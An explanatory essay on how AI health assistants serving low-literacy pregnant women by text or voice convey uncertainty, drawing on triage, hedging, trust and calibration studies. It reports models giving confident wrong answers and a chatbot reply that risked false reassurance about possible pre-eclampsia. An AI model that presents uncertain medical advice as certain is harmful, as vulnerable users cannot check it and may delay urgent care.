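# How an AI health assistant should communicate uncertainty by text message or voice to people with low literacy

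## What does uncertainty mean when medical advice comes by text message or phone call?

An AI health assistant is a computer system that answers people's health questions in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model (LLM), software that is trained on large amounts of text and writes replies to what a user types or says. In Africa and South Asia, these assistants often work by text message, WhatsApp or voice call, and many of their users are pregnant women and new mothers. Some users read with difficulty, live far from a clinic and cannot look up an answer. The assistant replies without examining them. Uncertainty in this setting therefore covers more than whether a medical statement is true.

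*Scaling up health-care access for pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence*, a profile from Canada's International Development Research Centre, describes Veronica Kavindu of Makueni County, Kenya. In the last trimester of her second pregnancy, she had headaches, swollen legs and abdominal cramps, and no access to a clinic. She texted PROMPTS, a free Kenyan SMS service in which software answers simple questions and people handle the serious ones. The service advised her to drink more water, raise her legs and visit a health centre if she started bleeding.

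Headaches and swollen feet are common in pregnancy and usually harmless. They can also accompany pre-eclampsia, a disorder of high blood pressure that typically develops after the 20th week and can progress to eclampsia, which means seizures. WHO's *Pre-eclampsia* (2025), a World Health Organization fact sheet, gives its frequency as 3–8% of women who give birth, and attributes around 42,000 deaths in 2023 to high blood pressure disorders of pregnancy as a group. To tell the harmless case from the dangerous one, the assistant would need to know:

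- how many weeks pregnant she is, or whether she has already given birth
- her blood pressure, and whether there is protein in her urine
- how bad the headache is, and whether it came on suddenly
- whether her face and hands are swollen too, and whether her sight has blurred
- whether this is her first pregnancy, and whether she has diabetes, kidney disease or a history of high blood pressure
- how far away the nearest clinic is, and whether she could get there tonight

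A nurse with a blood pressure cuff and a urine test could settle most of this in one visit. The assistant has eight words.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

The gaps concern her condition, the medical evidence, whether the model's answer is correct, and her chances of reaching care. *It’s okay to not know …*, a study of how medical teachers handle uncertainty, describes a similar scheme for doctors that Paul Han and colleagues proposed in 2011. It divides uncertainty into scientific questions about a disease, practical questions about the health system, and personal questions about the individual. Using software as an adviser adds the question of whether the model's answer is correct.

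The largest uncertainty is usually about the user's condition. *MATRI* (2026), on a WhatsApp assistant for maternal health in India, found that 781 real questions from users were often short, vague and written in a mix of languages, with incomplete details of symptoms or the stage of pregnancy. In *Script Gap* (2025), annotators sorted 3,153 WhatsApp messages to another maternal health organisation as emergency, non-emergency or "insufficient information". They used the last label for messages too vague to sort, such as "I am a BP (Blood Pressure) patient". When people independently labelled 200 of the messages a second time, the two labels agreed in 87.5% of cases.

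Some of the missing facts may already be in the service's records. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system that processes each message together with the patient's care programme and a profile that may include her due date and trimester, or the delivery date and the baby's age. The designers included this information because the same symptom can be urgent for one patient and routine for another. Such a profile can show how many weeks pregnant she is, but not her current blood pressure.

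The service also can't rely on the woman to volunteer the rest. Users seldom know what information a model lacks, as *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out, and a model can give a confident answer by assuming facts it never asked about, without saying so. For example, a reply that attributes headache and swelling to dehydration in effect assumes that her blood pressure is normal.

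A missing fact matters only if it could change the advice. In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) define this precisely for clinical scores. One such score, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so no other fact can change the high-risk result. But if a patient has high blood pressure, no heart failure or diabetes, and an unknown age and stroke history, the total could be anything from 1 to 4, and the doctor can't yet tell whether the risk is high. In general, if S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow, and θ is the threshold, the available facts are enough when S_min ≥ θ or S_max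 < θ.

The same test applies, more loosely, to the headache. The woman's headache could still have many causes. But once it is clear that she is more than 20 weeks pregnant, it is arguably settled that somebody should measure her blood pressure soon, because none of her other answers would make the check pointless. Those answers could still affect how soon, since a sudden, severe headache would make the check urgent. LLMs do not reliably distinguish settled questions from open ones. When Watanabe and colleagues added one relevant fact to cases that still remained open, all five models they tested became more likely to pick those cases as settled. GPT-5.5 made the wrong choice in 34% of pairs before the addition and 53% after it; at its highest reasoning setting, the rates were 1.7% and 5%.

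Even if the assistant had every fact about her, medical knowledge of what those facts mean is patchy, as her two symptoms show. WHO's list of common pre-eclampsia symptoms includes swelling of the hands and face but not the feet, whereas NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) describes pre-eclampsia as a condition that can start with swollen legs. The figures for headache differ widely. *Contemporary Clinical Management of the Cerebral Complications of Preeclampsia* cites a case-control study in which the odds of headache were about 5 times higher with pre-eclampsia than without. For *Identifying novel prodromal symptoms of eclampsia* (2026), Hastie, Ahmed and colleagues interviewed women in large referral hospitals in South Africa and Pakistan. Headache was reported by 74.1% of those with pre-eclampsia and 3.3% of those with normal blood pressure,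 a difference in odds of more than 80 times. Differences in whom the researchers recruited and how they asked probably explain much of the gap, but neither figure obviously applies to a woman texting from home.

Hastie and colleagues mainly studied the symptoms that come before a seizure. Headache was a weak guide, reported by 88.0% of women with eclampsia and 74.1% of those with pre-eclampsia alone. Twitching or jerking limbs separated the groups much better, at 30.5% against 1.0%. Between 1% and 2% of women with pre-eclampsia go on to eclampsia. Starting from 2%, and taking these percentages at face value, a headache raises the risk to about 2.4% and twitching limbs raise it to about 38%. That difference is a reason for an assistant to ask about twitching, but it comes from one study. The study asked women with eclampsia about their symptoms after the seizure, when they may have remembered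 the warnings better than other women would. Some uncertainty would remain however much research was done. Of two women with identical readings, one may have a seizure and the other not, and Frost (2026), in *Navigating Medicine's Uncertainties*, distinguishes this irreducible chance from the ignorance that better knowledge could remove.

The model may be wrong even when the facts are complete and the evidence is good. Frost recalls that in 1957 the sociologist Renée Fox divided doctors' uncertainty into what the individual doctor has not mastered, what the profession does not know, and the inability to tell one from the other. The third kind applies fairly strongly to LLMs. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct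 answer". They tested five models, the newest of which was GPT-5, and some kept choosing one of the remaining wrong answers with high confidence. This is a failure of calibration, the match between how sure a system says it is and how often it is right. The person receiving the answer can't see this failure, because all they get is a fluent sentence.

A woman may also be unable to act on the advice. *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care*, by Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that 40% of pregnant women in Kenya miss the recommended number of antenatal visits. Among the women Hastie and colleagues interviewed, 35% of those with eclampsia had received no antenatal care, compared with 17% of those with pre-eclampsia and 4% of those with normal blood pressure. Part of this difference reflects the mix of countries. Going without care was far more common in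 Pakistan, and women from there made up 54% of the eclampsia group, 30% of the pre-eclampsia group and 11% of the group with normal blood pressure. Even so, the women in most danger are probably often those whose blood pressure nobody has taken. "Get it checked" may mean a short walk for one of them and a day's journey for another, and the assistant cannot tell which from a text message.

Access belongs on the list because the purpose of certainty in medicine is to help someone decide what to do. Frost describes certainty as a threshold for action, which moves with the danger of the treatment, the danger of leaving the illness alone, and the burden of finding out more. Measuring blood pressure is harmless and untreated pre-eclampsia can kill, so a modest suspicion should be enough to send someone for a check. A long and expensive trip raises the threshold somewhat. I would not expect the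 trip to raise it much for a headache in the last trimester, but an assistant that doesn't know about the trip can't offer the nearer alternative.

### What the phone can carry

Any statement of uncertainty has to fit the channel, and SMS, which reaches the most people, has the least room. It works on any basic phone, and the Kenyan service needs no WhatsApp, internet or data charges, according to Gavi, the vaccine alliance. A single text holds 140 bytes, enough for 160 characters in the basic Latin alphabet, at 7 bits each, or 70 in most other scripts, at 16 bits each. Longer messages are split into parts that the phone rejoins, and 6 bytes of each part go to a label that keeps the parts in order. This leaves 153 characters per part in the basic alphabet and 67 in 16-bit scripts, under the standard from 3GPP (2010), the body that writes specifications for mobile networks. Twilio, a company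 that sends texts for businesses, caps a joined message at 1,600 characters in the basic alphabet and 700 in 16-bit scripts.

The lower limit also applies to some languages written in the Latin alphabet. Swahili uses only plain Latin letters, but Twi has ɛ and ɔ, and Hausa has ɓ, ɗ and ƙ. A single one of these letters usually switches the whole message to 16-bit characters. A reply to the woman with the headache could be: "Headache and swelling can be a sign of high blood pressure. Go to a clinic today and ask them to check it. If your sight blurs, go at once." This takes 139 characters, which leaves 21 for the name of the service, a reason to trust it, a question about how far along she is, and whatever the assistant should say about its own uncertainty. In 16-bit characters, a message of the same length would be sent in three parts.

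SMS also rules out the usual tools for explaining risk, such as charts. Links don't work on a phone without an internet connection, and a long explanation is split into several messages that must be read on a small screen, some of which may not arrive.

WhatsApp removes most of these limits for people who have a smartphone and data. It carries long text, pictures, reply buttons and voice notes, so a user can speak a question and listen to the answer. But *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints* (2026) describes a chatbot for mothers in Nigeria that could send free-form messages only within a window that opened when the user wrote. Outside that window, it had to use templates that WhatsApp had already approved. An assistant that wants to ask two days later whether a headache has gone may therefore have to use pre-approved wording. Of the 98,607 messages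 the bot sent, 21.8% failed.

Voice calls can play recorded messages or connect callers to a health worker. *Appropriation of mHealth Interventions for Maternal Health Care in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Maliwichi, Chigona and Sowon, 2021) reviewed three services that work on basic phones. In Ghana, Mobile Midwife sent weekly texts or recorded voice messages matched to the stage of pregnancy. Women without a phone could borrow one and call a toll-free number to hear their messages through interactive voice response, in which callers choose recordings, typically by pressing keys. Malawi's Chipatala Cha Pa Foni ("health center by phone") was a hotline where callers spoke to a health worker. South Africa's MomConnect sent texts, and a woman without a phone could receive them on an acquaintance's, so the acquaintance might read the messages about her pregnancy before she did.

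A recording can express only general doubt, because it was made before the caller rang. An LLM that talks with her could ask her questions. According to *Jacaranda Health*, a page by the funder Agency Fund, the Kenyan nonprofit behind PROMPTS planned a toll-free line of this kind in Swahili, with nurses to step in when a danger sign came up.

### Literacy, health literacy and numeracy

The funder's page describes the voice line as a way to overcome "language and literacy constraints". The voice line does overcome low literacy in the narrow sense of difficulty with reading, because a woman who cannot read "Go to a clinic today" can act on it once she hears it.

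People with low health literacy have difficulty understanding and using health information, whether they read it or hear it. Someone can hear every word of "you may have pre-eclampsia" without learning that the condition is dangerous, or that a woman can have it and feel well. Kavindu could read her texts, but she said afterwards, "I never knew dehydration could cause such symptoms", and she had no reason to have the medical knowledge needed to judge that explanation.

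Low numeracy is difficulty with numbers and probabilities. A blood pressure of 140/90 is the threshold for diagnosing pre-eclampsia, but the figure means nothing to a listener who does not know that, and she may not know whether to worry about "an 8% chance". Hearing the numbers read aloud does not help, so a voice service addresses only one of the three difficulties.

### Triage and its errors

Triage means sorting health complaints by how soon they need care. It is easiest when a message contains a danger sign, a symptom that needs urgent care whatever its cause, such as heavy bleeding in pregnancy. The message "My head aches and my feet are swollen" may contain a danger sign, depending on how bad the headache is.

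The assistant can miss an emergency by treating an urgent case as routine, or over-escalate by treating a routine case as urgent. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, who researches AI policy, raised the possibility of a missed emergency with NPR and asked, "Would someone catch that?" Over-escalation sends a family on a long trip or takes a nurse away from somebody sicker, and a woman who has made one unnecessary trip may hesitate the next time.

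Escalation is any move beyond an automated answer. It can be a handover or a referral, which reduce different uncertainties. In a handover, the assistant passes the conversation to a nurse or other clinician, who can ask better questions and catch the model's mistakes but still cannot measure anything. In a referral, the assistant or the nurse tells the user to go to a clinic or hospital, where staff can measure the user's blood pressure if the user can make the journey.

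False reassurance is a reply that leaves a user who needs care believing that it is safe to wait. A reply can do this even if every sentence in it is accurate. Advice to drink water, raise the legs and watch for bleeding is reasonable in late pregnancy, but WHO does not list bleeding among the symptoms of pre-eclampsia. A woman with pre-eclampsia who received this advice could see no blood and stay at home while her blood pressure rose. IDRC's short account may leave out part of Kavindu's exchange, and someone from the service did phone her to ask how she was.

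## What do people do with advice they cannot check, and does it help to admit doubt?

A correct reply does little good if the person receiving it misreads it or acts on the wrong part. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. For each scenario, they agreed on which of five actions was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

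The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind the choice.

When the models received a whole scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group picked the right action about as often as the model users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, which is more dangerous than overestimating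 it.

Communication failed on both sides. Participants often left out facts the model needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Partly as a result, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model.

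Participants' final lists then left out about half of what the models had got right. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were relevant, and a participant's final list had 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have worked almost as well. Doctors and chatbots often express doubt by listing several possible conditions, but these English-speaking internet users could not turn the list into a decision.

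They also had no way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The experiment ran between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger than the three it tested. They would probably pick the right action more often. But the older models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, so their medical knowledge was not what held people back on that measure. A newer model that asks for missing facts could recover some of what users leave out. It is less clear whether users would then act on the right suggestion, and Bean and colleagues decline to predict it. The participants were also role-playing, without the pain or fear that might make a real patient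 more or less careful.

### How wording changes what people do

When Bean and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, one answered that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how much an AI's apparent confidence affects whether people rely on it. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, and gave them hard geography questions, half in English and half in their other language. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

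Strongly worded openings won people's reliance 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. To see whether the models deserved it, the researchers had them answer exam questions and state their certainty. When GPT-4o used strong wording it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% in Japanese. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that somebody relies on a confident wrong answer:

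- English: 0.663 × 0.113 ≈ 7.5%
- Japanese: 0.789 × 0.149 ≈ 11.7%

The two rates come from different sets of questions, so the product is a rough index. The models were also from 2024. The finding about hedges, the words that weaken a claim, has probably aged better. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, yet the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. Hedging seems to be less effective as a warning where it is ordinary politeness. The study covered no African or South Asian language, so an operator cannot assume that "maybe" has the same effect in Swahili or Urdu as in English.

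Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain answers, which give no sign of confidence, even more than on emphatic ones. A text that reads "Drink more water and raise your legs" therefore probably comes across as certain, whatever the model's confidence.

In English, a hedge can greatly reduce how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 88% for "I'm sure it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's". The gap between those two may be noise, because all four figures are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase.

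### Hedged answers to medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied expressions of doubt in AI answers to medical questions. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. The researchers gave 404 online workers in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer unaided. They chose four questions that the AI had answered correctly and four that it had answered wrongly.

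One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. In a second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"), and in a third, half opened with an impersonal one ("It's unclear, but it seems like…"). A fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the internet. The researchers added the hedges at random, to right and wrong answers alike, so the experiment measured how people responded to the wording, not whether the doubt was justified.

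| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer correctly more often. Impersonal hedges changed agreement and accuracy in the same directions, but the changes were too small to be statistically significant. Almost all the gain in accuracy came on questions where the AI was wrong.

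People were less accurate when the AI hedged a correct answer, though. Among people who saw impersonal hedges, 94.8% answered correctly when the AI was right and did not hedge, compared with 83.1% when it was right and hedged. For first-person hedges, the drop was only about 3 points. If a health assistant hedged correct advice to go to a clinic, some people who should go would presumably not go.

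Trust also depended on the wording. On a five-point scale, people's willingness to use the system was 3.25 without hedges, 2.91 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. Their opinion of its competence and honesty hardly changed. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system had expressed doubt, 20.7% of the first-person group attributed it to the system's own limits, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting evidence or a hard question. So people may take "I'm not sure" as a reason to ask somebody better informed, and "it's not clear" as a sign that nobody knows. A few people thought the hedge was there to protect the company from blame.

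The people who never saw the AI did best, and 93% of their answers drew on their own internet search. The hedges supplied no information, but they led people to search for it themselves. People in the first-person group did their own search for 23.0% of the AI's unhedged answers and 34.1% of its hedged ones.

### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

An operator might still fear that a service that admits doubt will lose its users. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people, and a fifth on the BBC News website, that tested whether communicating uncertainty lowers trust. In one of them, people read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure was uncertain and could be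 somewhat higher or lower.

Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range lowered trust in the people behind the number by 0.03, and the sentence lowered it by 0.21. On the BBC site, a range made no detectable difference to trust in the number or the people behind it. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range slightly lowered trust in the number and did not change trust in its source.

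These results are reassuring about news statistics, but nobody in the experiments had to act on the unemployment figure, whereas a pregnant woman with a headache has to decide what to do. Education may matter as well. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes small focus groups in which Schapira and colleagues showed women an estimate of the benefit of breast screening with a confidence interval, a range that expresses the uncertainty of an estimate. Women in the less-educated groups found the interval confusing and trusted the information less, while those in the more-educated groups generally wanted patients to see it. This is thin evidence, but the women in the less-educated groups are more like the users of a text-message service than the BBC's readers are.

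The most closely related experiments with medical advice also had mixed results. Xanthos (2026), in *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, reviews two American experiments in which people read about an ear infection. In both, admitting that the diagnosis was uncertain made people expect antibiotics less. It also lowered their trust in the first experiment, but in the second, which included a treatment recommendation, the difference in trust was not statistically significant. Xanthos points out that comparing the two experiments cannot show that the recommendation protected trust.

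### No search engine, and somebody else's phone

In most of these experiments, people who doubted the answer could turn to another source or answer. Rathi and colleagues offered "look it up" as the alternative to relying on the AI, and Kim and colleagues let people search freely. With yes-or-no questions, anyone who rejected a "yes" also had another answer. A woman with a basic phone who doubts "drink water and rest" has no opposite answer to choose. She can follow the advice, ignore it, travel to a clinic or ask whoever is nearby.

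*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, found that explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, whether right or wrong, while linked sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. An SMS can include a short explanation, but users without internet access cannot open linked sources, so they lose the more useful check.

The person nearby is often a relative. In *Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai* (Urdu for "there are no questions"), Hameed, Umar and colleagues (2026) offered 48 pregnant women in Lahore, Pakistan, a WhatsApp chatbot that could read and speak. Of the women, 71% had their own smartphone, 21% shared one and the rest had none. Recruitment ran through July and August 2025, and by September only nine women had used the chatbot, five of them more than once.

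Even a woman's own phone was rarely private. Husbands took phones out of the house, in-laws monitored their use and children interrupted. Many women asked a mother-in-law or sister-in-law to sit with them while they tried the chatbot. A 20-year-old who liked the chatbot still asked "whether whatever it says will have any effect on my household". Another woman recalled that when she reported pain in her first pregnancy, her mother and mother-in-law told her it was normal, or that she was making excuses to avoid work.

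A hedge therefore reaches people who may already have made up their minds. "This could be high blood pressure, but we can't be sure" can easily become "they aren't sure" when a husband repeats it. This is a guess, because Hameed and colleagues did not test how messages change as relatives pass them on, but it fits what they saw.

Hedged messages also go to women who are used to putting up with discomfort. Some said they had no questions and then described dizziness or constant pain. A teacher in her ninth month of pregnancy, in hospital with gestational diabetes and short of breath, had not sought help because she believed this was "just what a mother has to endure". A doubtful message would have given her another reason to wait.

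Relatives help as well as obstruct. They arranged transport, paid fees and remembered what the doctor had said, and several women plainly wanted them involved. A message may therefore need to persuade the person who holds the fare money, so it should give a reason that the woman can pass on and would not mind that person reading.

Some users may instead trust an assistant too much. Hameed and colleagues mention that community health workers in India treated answers from an assistant called ASHABot as authoritative when they matched official guidelines. Women in Lahore ranked the chatbot below the doctor and saw it as something to consult now and then. The researchers recruited these women in hospitals, so the study leaves out women who never reach one and have no doctor's opinion to compare with the chatbot's.

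### Telling the truth about doubt, or giving an instruction

One response to this evidence is that users are owed the truth about doubt so that they can choose for themselves. Xanthos argues that patients need the information that bears on their choices, including what is uncertain and what may happen if they wait. This duty holds even when the truth does not relieve their anxiety or improve their symptoms, because it rests on their right to make an informed choice. A supporter could add that the patient pays for the trip and lives with the result.

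Xanthos wants an admission of doubt to be more specific than "I'm not sure". It should cover whether the disease is present, what a test has ruled out, why the plan is reasonable and which changes should bring the patient back. Nobody should invent a probability where no reliable one exists. As evidence that this kind of openness can work, Xanthos cites a 2024 Cochrane review of decision aids, which are materials that help patients weigh their options. In 21 studies with 9,377 people, those who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their informed values. But researchers designed each aid for a particular decision, and few would fit in a text message.

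Opponents think the system should resolve the doubt itself and send a clear instruction. They argue that somebody has to decide despite the uncertainty, and that a frightened person with the least medical knowledge is badly placed to do it. Osman and colleagues, whom van der Bles and colleagues quote as critics, argue that the drive for openness about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good".

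Hameed and colleagues make a narrower argument that is closer to this setting. Gynaecologists in Lahore told the researchers that they spoke gently in outpatient clinics and bluntly in labour-room emergencies. The researchers recommend that chatbots do the same, with a directive mode for emergencies and humans reviewing the escalation. They argue that a message needs enough authority to hold up on a shared phone, in a noisy clinic and when a relative retells it. They do not recommend giving orders about everything, and they also want chatbots to strengthen women's voice in family decisions.

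Bean and colleagues' results count against simply passing doubt on to the user. Participants chose from a list of possibilities little better than chance. The models alone picked the right action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. Users would therefore have done better by copying the model's choice, provided they had first given it all the relevant details. Kim and colleagues found that hedges helped, but the benefit depended partly on a search engine, and people who saw hedged answers still got fewer questions right than people who had no AI.

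The same studies raise equally serious problems for telling users what to do. Because the advice was right only 56.3% of the time, a user who always followed it would have taken the wrong action in more than two cases out of five, although some of those errors were only one step away on the five-point scale. Clear wording also conveys wrong advice as effectively as right advice. When Kim and colleagues' AI was wrong and did not hedge, 33.0% of people reached the right answer, compared with 64.7% of those who never saw its answer. Better models make fewer mistakes, which strengthens the case for instruction, but users who have learned to obey will be less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

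The two positions are closer than they look, because an assistant can be unsure what is causing a symptom and still be fairly sure what the person should do. The cause of the woman's headache is unknown, but there is little doubt that she needs a blood pressure check. The message "Go and have it checked" hides nothing from her, as long as it does not imply that the cause is known. A supporter of disclosure can accept this message, because the duty to disclose covers information that bears on her choice. The two positions conflict mainly when the right action is itself uncertain or depends on something only she knows.

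### One affordable trip

Money often creates that conflict. Doctors in Lahore told Hameed and colleagues that women said they had missed visits because the money had gone on school fees, and a single consultation often took a whole day. Suppose the woman with the headache has saved one bus fare. If she spends it today and the clinic finds nothing, she may be unable to get there later if labour goes wrong.

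Let p be the chance that she has a problem that the clinic could treat today, and q the chance that an emergency will come later when she has no fare. Let H_now and H_later be the harm of missing care on each occasion. She should go today if

p × H_now > q × H_later

As an invented example, suppose the harm is the same in both cases. If p is 8% and q is 15%, she should save the fare. If a neighbour would lend her the money in two emergencies out of three, q falls to 5% and she should go. The assistant may have a rough idea of p, which the woman lacks, but only she knows how likely the neighbour is to lend.

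The calculation underestimates the benefit of going for this headache. Untreated high blood pressure makes a later emergency more likely, so a trip today could also reduce q, and the advice should probably still be to go. With a vaguer complaint earlier in pregnancy, going might or might not be the better choice.

A vague hedge serves a patient badly when someone else controls the money for her care. "This may be high blood pressure, but I'm not sure" doesn't give her a useful idea of how likely the condition is, and it gives the person with the money a reason to say no. An instruction alone is also a problem, because it assumes she can afford to follow it. If she stays at home, the service may record that she ignored its advice, although Xanthos distinguishes being unable to get care from making an informed decision to refuse it.

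A better message would admit that the cause is uncertain, state clearly what to do and let her reply if she cannot go, for instance because of the fare. It could read, "Headache and swelling late in pregnancy can mean dangerous high blood pressure. Only a check can tell. Go to a clinic today. If you cannot, reply 1." At 148 characters, it fits in a single SMS. It gives her a reason she can repeat to her husband, and its one admission of doubt directs her to the clinic instead of a search engine that she doesn't have. None of these experiments tested such a message on people who would have to pay for the journey.

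A strict supporter of disclosure would still object that the message omits the fact that most headaches and swollen feet in pregnancy are harmless. A supporter of instruction would reply that, if the message included this fact, it would be the one sentence her mother-in-law remembered. For a headache in the last trimester, the omission seems defensible, because knowing the fact should not change what the woman does. When it is unclear whether a complaint justifies the trip, leaving out the chance that it is harmless would take the decision away from the family that has to pay for the trip.

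## Can the model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Expressing doubt helps only when the answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues added hedges at random, and some people abandoned correct answers as a result. To do better, an operator needs a signal that distinguishes unreliable replies from reliable ones before they are sent. LLMs offer several such signals, but researchers have tested them mostly on exam and trivia questions, which differ in important ways from a pregnant woman's text message.

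### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of an LLM's calibration, the match between how sure it is and how often it is right, is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the model's answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

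N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those that were right, and conf_b is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers in total, all at 90% confidence, and 70 are right. Its ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20.

Now suppose the model also gives 300 answers at 60% confidence, of which 180 are right. The gap in that bin is zero, so the ECE falls to (100/400) × 0.20 + (300/400) × 0 = 0.05, even though the model still gave 30 wrong answers at 90% confidence. A low ECE can therefore hide a small group of confident mistakes, which are the ones that matter most in a health service.

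A model can have zero calibration error even if its confidence scores don't help anyone spot its wrong answers. For example, it might be right 70% of the time and attach 70% confidence to every answer. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

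### Four ways to read confidence

The most direct signal is the probability that the model assigns to its own words. An LLM builds a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers look only at the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 1. If A has 48%, B 16%, C 8%, D 8% and irrelevant tokens the other 20%, the confidence in A is 0.48 / 0.80 = 60%. An open answer has no single deciding letter, so a common shortcut is to average the probabilities of all its tokens. Many companies that sell access to their models do not reveal these probabilities.

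An operator can estimate a model's confidence without access to its internals by asking it the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counting how many answers match. If eight match, the confidence is 80%. Open-ended answers rarely match word for word, so a second model has to judge which ones mean the same thing, and every extra sample costs money. A model that gives the same wrong answer all ten times also scores 100%.

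The operator can instead ask the model to rate how confident it is. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had each model answer a medical question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

The last signal is hedging in the reply, such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". To compare hedges with the other signals, researchers have to turn each phrase into a number, usually by asking people how sure it sounds.

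### How the four signals compare

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested all four measures of confidence on 23 versions of openly available models, using multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across ten samples, hedges, and finally stated percentages, which clustered on multiples of five. Both hedges and stated percentages sometimes implied a confidence below 25%, even though a blind guess among four options would be right 25% of the time.

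Asking for a hedge also seemed to make the models' token probabilities less well calibrated. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11 when the models gave only a letter and 0.28 when they had to give a hedge with it.

The ranking changed for open questions, which are closer to what a health assistant receives. Terranova and her colleagues gave five mid-sized models 500 questions per language without the answer options. Hedges did better than average token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.490 against 0.537, though both results are very poor. The researchers' explanation is that averaged token probabilities mostly track how fluent a sentence is. The models were right only about a quarter of the time, so if nearly all the error was overconfidence, their hedges implied an average confidence of about 74%. Neither method was much better than chance (0.5) at separating right answers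 from wrong ones, with discrimination of 0.56 for hedges and 0.55 for token probabilities.

These were small models, and calibration improved with size. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested larger ones on three sets of short factual questions. For GPT-5-mini, the expected calibration errors were as follows (lower is better):

| Signal | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
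|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges, no special instruction | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Stated number | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Agreement was best calibrated on every set. Telling the model to hedge when unsure also helped on every set, and an operator can do it with one line of text.

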